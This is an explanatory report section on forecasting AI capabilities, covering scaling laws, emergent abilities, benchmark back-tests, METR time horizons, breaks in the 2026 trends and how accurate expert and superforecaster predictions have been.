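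Such validation is hard, as one outside attempt shows. *Retrospective on 'GPT-4 Predictions' After the Release of GPT-4* reviews a forecast that assumed a power law for loss, a straight-line relation between loss and MMLU scores, and no major improvement in algorithms. The forecast predicted a loss of 1.87, and the retrospective estimates that GPT-4's real loss was about 1.85. But it calculated that estimate from GPT-4's MMLU score, using the same kind of straight-line relation, so the agreement is not an independent check on the loss.

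### Why a smooth loss can give jumpy scores

Loss is an average over all tokens, and only a few of them matter for any one task. If one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, raising the probability a model gives those answers from 0.7% to nearly 100% would lower its average loss by only 0.005, which a forecaster watching the loss would barely notice.

Gradual improvement looks sudden on tasks with many steps. If a model completes each step correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it completes a ten-step task correctly with probability p^10.

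| Success on each step | Success on all ten steps |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Raising a model's per-step accuracy from 50% to 80% is a large improvement, but it hardly changes the model's score on a ten-step task. Most of the gain in score comes above 80%. Small forecasting errors also grow over the ten steps. If a forecaster expects 95% accuracy per step and is wrong by two points in either direction, the final score will be 48% or 74% instead of 60%.

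Thresholds have a similar effect. Many tests count only the answer to which the model gives the highest probability. On a question with two possible answers, the score goes from 0 to 1 when the probability of the right one rises from 0.45 to 0.55. The total score rises smoothly if a benchmark's questions vary in difficulty, because models pass these thresholds at different times, but it can jump if the questions are all alike.

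Multiple-choice tests add another complication because the score depends on the probabilities a model gives to the specific wrong choices as well as to the right one. Schaeffer and colleagues studied this using five families of models and twelve benchmarks in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). For example, a small model may give the right choice a probability of 0.3 and the most likely wrong choice 0.2, and so answer correctly. A larger model may give them 0.4 and 0.45. Its loss on the right choice is lower (0.92 instead of 1.20), but it gets the question wrong. Each step from the raw probabilities to the final score weakens the relation with compute. To predict the score, a forecaster also has to predict how the probability of each wrong choice will change.

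### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) points out that developers can predict a model's loss well enough to justify a large investment without knowing which abilities they are paying for. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right, while the version with 13 billion got 8% and the version with 175 billion got 80%.

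*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper lists dozens of examples.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps mostly come from how researchers score the tests. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic answers with some correct digits, the jumps became steady improvement. With more test questions, they also found that small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only if the model rated the right choice highest.

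This is good evidence that ability improves gradually behind many of the jumps in scores, and Wei and colleagues had noticed that loss on some tasks improved before the scores did. The jumps can still matter, because the strict score may be closer to what users care about. An accountant, for example, has no use for a sum with four correct digits out of five. The scoring rule also can't explain every surprise. On Hindsight Neglect, scores fell and then rose, which can't happen if the rule only stretches or compresses a steadily rising ability.

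Forecasters should first predict a measure that gives partial credit, then convert that prediction to the strict score. They have to choose the measure before the strict score jumps, which is harder than finding one afterward that makes the curve smooth.

### Back-tests of benchmark scores

In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, Owen (2024) tested how well compute predicts scores for models from eleven architectures. When he extrapolated to ten times more compute, the average error was 6 percentage points for the overall score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks, and 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks. If errors on different tasks were independent, averaging 23 of them would reduce an 18-point error to about 4 points. The 6-point error is larger than that, which suggests that some of the error affects many tasks at once, though the comparison is rough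 because the two figures cover different sets of tasks.

These errors are much larger than OpenAI's, although Owen extrapolated over a far shorter range. OpenAI predicted one model's loss from smaller models built by the same methods. Owen predicted test scores across models whose developers used different data and training methods.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They divided the models into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the earlier groups and predicted the next one. Some methods predicted the benchmark score directly from compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, then converted it to a score with an S-shaped curve. One measure was the chess-style rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better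 of two models' answers. The other, PC-1, is the single number that best summarizes a model's results across benchmarks. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points for the best models of their time.

| General measure used | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

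Release date predicted scores better than compute in both two-step methods. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that this is because release date reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. The ranking is uncertain because few models were the best of their time, and the comparison does not include a forecast of no change.

They then forecast scores for a future date, January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench, they predicted 54% for a simple agent and 87% for the best one. (An agent here is a model plus the software that lets it use tools.) The best published score at the start of 2026 was 80.9%, which Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. With the SWE-bench team's own minimal agent software, the same model scored about 74%.

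| Agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at the time of the forecast | Forecast for January 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 33% | 54% | about 74% |
| Best | 62% | 87% | 81% |

Both forecasts were more accurate than assuming no change, which would have missed by about 41 points for the simple agent and 19 for the best one. But Pimpale and colleagues expected the choice of agent software to change the score by 33 points, and it changed it by about 7. Newer models depended much less on elaborate software. The forecasters had warned that their figures might be too low because their method ignored recent gains from letting models compute for longer before answering. The forecast was too low for the simple agent but not for the best one.

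They forecast that the best agent would score 66% on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. Anthropic reported in autumn 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 76.5% of the tasks, but the model had ten attempts at each, so the figures are not directly comparable.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

Forecasters need a measure that continues to rise after individual benchmarks become saturated, which happens when the best models score so high that a test no longer separates them. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale for this purpose. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They model the score of model m on benchmark b as

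score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer adjusts these numbers together until the formula reproduces the known scores as closely as possible. Many scores can be missing. For example, the method can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if they have no test in common, as long as models released in between share tests with both.

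The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and an α of 0.1, a model at 130 would score 27%, one at 140 would score 50%, and one at 150 would score 73%. A model at 180 would score 98%, and another ten points of capability would add only about one percentage point, so measuring further progress would require harder benchmarks.

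The index is calculated without assuming that capability depends on compute or time, so researchers can use it to test whether it does. But a single number doesn't show differences between skills. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at using a web browser can have the same index as one that is average at both, and a company couldn't tell from a forecast of the index which of them it will get. The equal spacing of the units also comes from the formula, so a gain from 130 to 140 need not have the same practical value as a gain from 140 to 150.

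### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes pretraining loss as a common measure of progress for all AI developers. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied that this measure misses reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to good results. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) accepts that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used, which come from OpenAI's loss data and Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

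| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

On the example benchmark with a difficulty of 140, GPT-4o would score 21% and o3 would score 71%, although their losses are almost the same. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower index. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a rough minimum for a model's capability but no maximum.

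According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A forecaster who relied on loss would have missed most of the progress in that period. Loss has since become more informative about new models. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that it has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before.

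OpenAI now expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news. Nobody could tell whether that forecast came true, because it doesn't specify a task or a score. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

Outsiders who forecast from compute also often have to guess how much a developer used. Faisal reports that Anthropic disclosed that it trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, far less than outside estimates. A forecaster who fitted a curve to those estimates would have underestimated what a given amount of compute can achieve.

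The results of reinforcement learning may also be predictable. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to study how scores rise with training. They found that scores follow an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling, which depends on the training method. They fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 processor-hours and correctly predicted the second half. This is a much shorter extrapolation than OpenAI's factor of 10,000, and the test problems were of the same kind as the training problems.

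Performance on other kinds of problems may follow a different trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three measures around the time developers began using more reinforcement learning, but not on a fourth, based on a programming test called WeirdML. That test allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their training on such conditions.

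Scores also depend on how much compute a model uses to answer. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, had a model attempt each problem in a smaller version of SWE-bench up to 250 times. The share of problems with at least one correct solution rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, and the increase followed a regular curve. A model that succeeds 1% of the time on a given problem has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts.

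A forecast of a benchmark score has to specify how many attempts the model gets and how the final answer is chosen. In SWE-bench, hidden tests can identify the correct solution among 250 attempts. A programmer with a new problem may not have such tests, and would have to find the correct solution by reading the code.

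## Extrapolating progress over time, and breaks in the trend

Forecasters outside an AI company rarely know how much compute went into a model, but they know when it came out. So many of them plot progress over time and extend the line, as Russell and Norvig did for chess.

### Back-tests on 53 technologies

Older technologies provide good evidence on how well extrapolation works. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 products, including transistors, solar panels, polyester fiber and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They back-tested the trends by starting at every possible year and using the previous five yearly changes to forecast later costs. This produced 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

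They treated each cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the logarithm of the cost in year t, the drift μ is its average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation σ. Shocks don't fade in this model, so if solar panels become unexpectedly cheap this year, the forecaster extends the trend from the new price and doesn't expect a return to the old trend line.

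A forecast for τ years ahead can go wrong because new shocks accumulate, which adds σ²τ to the variance of the error. It can also go wrong because the forecaster has to estimate the drift from only m past yearly changes. That estimate has a variance of σ²/m, and the forecast multiplies its error by τ, which adds σ²τ²/m. Together:

error variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The table shows the typical error (one standard deviation) for a technology with yearly shocks of about 10%, or σ = 0.1. A factor of 1.37 means the cost could easily turn out 37% higher than forecast, or 27% lower.

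| Years ahead | Error factor with 5 past changes | Error factor with 20 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.37 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 1.73 | 1.47 |
| 20 | 2.72 | 1.88 |

The actual errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the mean squared error was about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to persistent shocks, meaning that another good year tends to follow an unusually good one. After they added a correction for this, the formula matched the errors well at almost every forecast horizon, although they had fitted the size of the correction to those same errors. For solar panels, whose price had been falling by about 10% a year, the basic formula gives about a 1% chance that they would cost more in 2030 than in 2013, and the corrected formula gives about 5%.

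Some of the records contain clear trend breaks, but these were too small or too rare to make extrapolation useless. Forecasts improved with longer records, up to the 16 yearly changes that Farmer and Lafond tested in detail. This suggests that the drift was fairly stable. Forecasts more than about 11 years ahead tended to overestimate progress.

The results probably make the method look more accurate than it is, because Farmer and Lafond selected the technologies after seeing the whole record. They dropped 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the start of those records could not have known which ones to leave out. But better data would probably have reduced the errors, since the costs don't account for changes such as the rising quality of televisions.

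Forecasting progress from a measure of effort instead of time may not help much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on how much of a product manufacturers had made so far. In the vast majority of cases, both were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known trend of this kind in AI is the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives AI agents a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, that take people anywhere from seconds to many hours. Skilled professionals attempt the same tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits an S-shaped curve to each agent's results, which one can write as

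P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which P is 50%. An agent with a time horizon of five hours and a β of 0.86 would complete 93% of 15-minute tasks, 80% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 20-hour tasks.

A five-hour time horizon doesn't mean that a company can give the model every task that would take a person less than five hours, or that the model works for five hours. It usually finishes much faster than a person. One of the method's main developers at METR makes both points and adds that horizons vary by kind of work. They are similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where the model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

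The trend is more certain than any one model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times, however, could move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If all the times are too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor and the growth rate stays the same. An error that increases with task length would change it. For example, if METR assigned its strongest programmers to the hardest tasks, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and progress would look slower. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

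The same proportional increase in time horizon may also represent more progress at some points on the scale than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed this easy range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the trend probably exaggerates their progress in that period relative to later progress.

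### From seven months to 3.6

In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-tested 14 models. The long-run doubling time hardly changed, but recent growth looked faster.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
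|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not re-test models from before 2023, so the first row of revised figures uses the old estimates for them. In the other rows, the change comes mostly from the choice of tasks. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, though neither model had changed. METR considers the new set of tasks better but thinks it has a slightly different mix of difficulty.

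METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This is between January's figures for models since 2023 and models since 2024. Only part of the fall from seven months to 3.6 therefore reflects what happened in 2026, since much of it was already visible in January when older models were left out.

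The choice of slope soon affects the forecast more than anything else does. In the table, the starting horizon is five hours and a month of work is 167 hours.

| Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years | Time to reach a month of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 16 hours | 54 hours | 35 months |
| 3.6 months | 50 hours | 508 hours | 18 months |

Timeline models that start from the time horizon have the same uncertainty. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, a longer record reduces forecast error, because the τ²/m term shrinks as the record length m grows. With two years of data, error in the estimated slope adds as much variance to a two-year forecast as new shocks do. But a long record helps only if the old slope still applies. If it doesn't, the forecast falls behind by a further factor of three each year.

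### Cotra's forecast for 2026

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, had to choose which growth rate to extrapolate. The best measured model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Because recent growth might have been faster than that trend, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

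Seven weeks later, Cotra thought this was much too low. METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra now guessed that agents' horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure them.

A good forecaster should see an outcome above their 80th percentile one time in five, so one such outcome is weak evidence of poor calibration. It is stronger evidence against the seven-month trend. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks, and their fitted relation gives a σ of about 0.92 for a technology that doubles every seven months. With that σ and a slope estimated from six yearly changes, the one-year forecast would be 16 hours. Its 80th percentile would be about 38 hours, close to Cotra's, and the chance of exceeding 100 hours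 would be only about 3% or 4%. This calculation is rough because the relation comes from the costs of products that improved more slowly than AI.

The forecast may be impossible to resolve precisely, because the best models have nearly saturated METR's tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 hours, close to the previous model's horizon, to 66 hours, far above Cotra's 80th percentile. The set contained only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, which left little room to distinguish it from a stronger model. METR had also timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the human times for the rest.

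New, longer tasks would only partly solve the problem. Cotra points out that a team can divide a month of programming into smaller pieces much more easily than an hour of it. If AI agents can divide work the same way, a model that reliably does two-week tasks might complete far longer projects, and a horizon in months would mean little. One of Cotra's colleagues has instead proposed measuring how long a large team would take.

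Another difficulty is that METR's tasks have results a computer can check. Developers can use such tasks for reinforcement learning, so models get more practice on work with clear, fast feedback than on work without it. The METR developer quoted above says it is hard to make gradable tasks that don't overestimate real-world performance. Cotra believed in March that agents could already do some very precisely specified jobs that would take a person more than 100 hours, such as writing a compiler, though their measured horizon was 12 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds the opposite gap in everyday work inside AI companies, where models complete far shorter tasks than extrapolated horizons suggest.

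### The break in OpenAI's loss

Pretraining loss avoids some of these problems because it doesn't saturate in the same way and doesn't require timing humans on tasks. Cotra and Denain, together with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two connected lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. A forecaster who extended the old line nine months from February would have expected loss to fall by less than 0.02, but on the new line it fell by about 0.12.

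The size of the break depends on how the data are fitted. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), other fits make the recent decline four to ten times as fast as the earlier one. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact, and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. The figures also may not be adjusted for a change OpenAI made between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how it divides text into tokens. The newer method uses fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. This could have hidden some progress in 2024 and made the old slope look too flat, but it can't explain why loss fell quickly in 2026.

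### Rival explanations

The most consequential explanation is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. If so, better models would help to build their successors, and growth could keep accelerating. The most detailed outside evidence is METR's study of Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff between August and October 2026. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the 1.9-fold estimate. When METR varied its methods, the estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any break in the trend, to 2.9.

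METR estimated that AI might account for about 80% of the acceleration, with substantial uncertainty. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but had no decisive evidence for AI's role, which Anthropic's staff disagreed about. AI systems had not yet carried out major model-training tasks independently. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. METR also discloses that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

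The shape of the break is also open to dispute. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a one-time jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also matches the data well. A jump and a steeper slope lead to different forecasts. If an index was rising by 15 points a year, a jump of 7 points with no change in slope would put it 37 points higher after two years. A slope 1.9 times as steep, with no jump, would put it 57 points higher, and the gap between the two forecasts would keep widening.

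In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation for the fast decline in OpenAI's loss, which is that delayed gains arrived together. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the improvements people had found in the meantime, and used newly available computing power. The decline should slow once this backlog is gone. Overall, loss has fallen by roughly 0.05 a year since GPT-3.5, and this average might be a better guide to the next few years than either of the two slopes.

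Training models to reason could explain the breaks in capability indexes. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared, and that METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a blogger's ongoing page of comments, breaks Epoch's index down by company. The 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI, while Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025, when it also became about twice as fast. Because each company sped up only once, nostalgebraist suggests that the same change in training could have reached Anthropic later. If coding agents had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, growth would be expected to reach about four times the original rate. However, Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, so this explanation requires its large-scale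 reasoning training to have come well after that.

Reinforcement learning can't explain the break in OpenAI's loss, because developers measure loss before reinforcement learning begins. The delay explanation concerns OpenAI's pretraining, so it can't explain the break in Anthropic's index. AI assistance could have contributed to both breaks, but because it could explain any break, it is hard to rule out using any single one. METR (2026) points out that to isolate AI's contribution, researchers would have to estimate how much people and additional compute contributed.

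Better pretraining should also raise test scores, so the break in OpenAI's loss ought to appear in capability indexes. Neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's shows a break in early 2026. According to Techkoll, METR researchers published a possible explanation in a note on December 5. They suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason before answering. While OpenAI's loss was flat, as with GPT-4o and o3, its progress may have come mostly from using these tokens better. More of it may have come from pretraining since then, so total progress could have stayed steady. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

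Kaplan had published Anthropic's loss curve the day before. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had continued to fall in earlier years. One would expect this difference if a backlog caused much of OpenAI's break. But a backlog at OpenAI can't explain any acceleration at Anthropic, so something else probably contributed. The two companies used different test data, so the slopes aren't directly comparable.

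### Whether anyone forecast the breaks

Forecasters had considered an acceleration before these breaks appeared. METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025) defined progress in terms of "effective compute". If a new model uses twice the compute, and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. But this definition depends on judging when two very different models perform equally well, and a single benchmark isn't enough to determine this.

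The breaks became clear only afterwards. Epoch AI identified the April 2024 break by comparing the two years before it with the two years after. In spring 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might have started an acceleration but that it was too early to tell. In November 2026, METR published an estimate that dated the change to October 2025. Cotra adjusted her forecast for faster growth in advance, but only from just under 20 hours to 24, and in response to data that already hinted at it.

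Some delay in detecting a break is unavoidable. If the doubling time falls from 7 months to 3.6, the new trend takes more than seven months to reach double the old one. METR's margins of error have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, so one model's time horizon would hardly reveal the break before then. For Opus 4.6, the upper limit was 5.5 times the estimate, and the two trends would take a year and a half to differ by that much. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because the models attempt the same tasks, and several results together are more informative than one. But METR doesn't test every release, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

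Analysts can also find breaks that aren't there. A line with a bend always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, because it has more numbers to adjust. Epoch AI therefore tested its candidate curves on data it had not used to fit them. OpenAI's new slope is based on less than a year of models, so nobody has yet had time to test it the same way.

Lorica reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could break the trend as early as 2027, partly through the work of AI itself. This suggestion has a date but no probability or size, so a 2027 without such breakthroughs would not show that it was wrong. A forecast could be scored if it gave, for example, a 60% chance that OpenAI's loss would fall by more than 0.156 during 2027.

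An agreement between companies could also change the trend. Pachocki has proposed that developers set common limits on loss and wait to cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. If they agree, loss may level off regardless of what researchers discover. Anthropic warns that companies would then have a reason to seek more gains from reinforcement learning, since loss does not measure those gains.

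## Scored forecasts by experts, superforecasters and survey panels

People can use knowledge that a trend line leaves out, such as news of a new training method or of a company's decision to concentrate on mathematics. Researchers have tested whether such people forecast AI well by asking them questions with resolution rules fixed in advance. Most forecasts of AI capabilities that have resolved so far were too low, but the size of the error varied greatly between groups and questions.

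### Who made the forecasts

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. They included experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and superforecasters, people who had been among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. Of the 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the forecasts on those 38 with the results.

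Around the end of 2024, the publication AI Digest invited people to forecast AI progress in 2025, and 421 took part. Epoch AI reports that most of them came from AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually of five years or less. They expected faster progress than most people do. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

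The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, also run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has surveyed the same people every month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys. The panel had 339 experts (computer scientists, economists, AI industry employees and policy researchers), 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. On many questions, panelists gave their 25th, 50th and 75th percentile forecasts. The institute rewards accuracy with a scoring rule under which people do best by stating what they believe.

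People who agree to join a panel may differ from those who don't. About 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. In contrast, 8% worked at a leading AI company, down from 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues found that reweighting the groups to correct for this hardly changed the results, but weighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded.

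### Forecasts of test scores

Participants in the 2022 tournament had to predict scores on three benchmarks and the year in which AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the results, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

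| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each figure is the chance a forecaster gave to a result at least as good as the actual one, a calibrated forecaster's figures should average about 50%, because results should land above and below the median equally often. With four independent questions, a calibrated forecaster would average as low as the superforecasters about 0.1% of the time, and as low as the experts about 4% of the time. But the questions aren't independent, because someone who underestimated language models in general would have been too low on all of them.

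Although the participants underestimated AI progress, they were too optimistic about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

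Individual participants also failed to beat two baseline rules, "no change" and "the trend continues". Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that this median beat "no change" and no evidence that it beat the trend rule. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favors simple rules, but "no change" would have done badly on the AI questions.

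The AI Digest respondents, who forecast only a year ahead, did better. In the table, RE-Bench is a set of machine-learning research problems on which a score of 1 matches human experts. OSWorld tests simple computer tasks, and FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
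|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast beat a forecast of no change on all five benchmarks, though only narrowly on SWE-bench Verified, where it missed by 7 points and a forecast of no change would have missed by 9. The median forecast was slightly less accurate than Pimpale and colleagues' fitted trend curves on the two benchmarks where a comparison is possible. For almost the same date, those curves gave 87% for SWE-bench Verified and 66% for Cybench.

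The close match on RE-Bench is uncertain because the result comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher. Some respondents also forecast scores above 1.82, the estimated maximum.

The expert panel started several months later and did worse on FrontierMath, the only benchmark in the table that both groups forecast for the end of 2025. Its members saw a lower starting score, 19%, because the institute used Epoch AI's own measurements. The table compares the median expert's forecasts with the actual results by the dates shown.

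| Question | Median expert | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 31% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | 55% | 94% (September 2026) |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% | 94% (September 2026) |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | at least 33% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2030 | 33% | at least 33% |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | at least 3.1 hours (May 2026) |

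The 94% figure comes from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd, a member of the panel, reports having forecast 32% for the end of 2026. That date is probably a mistake, because the panel's questions covered 2025, 2027 and 2030. A forecast of 32% would fit the 2025 question, for which the median expert forecast was 31%.

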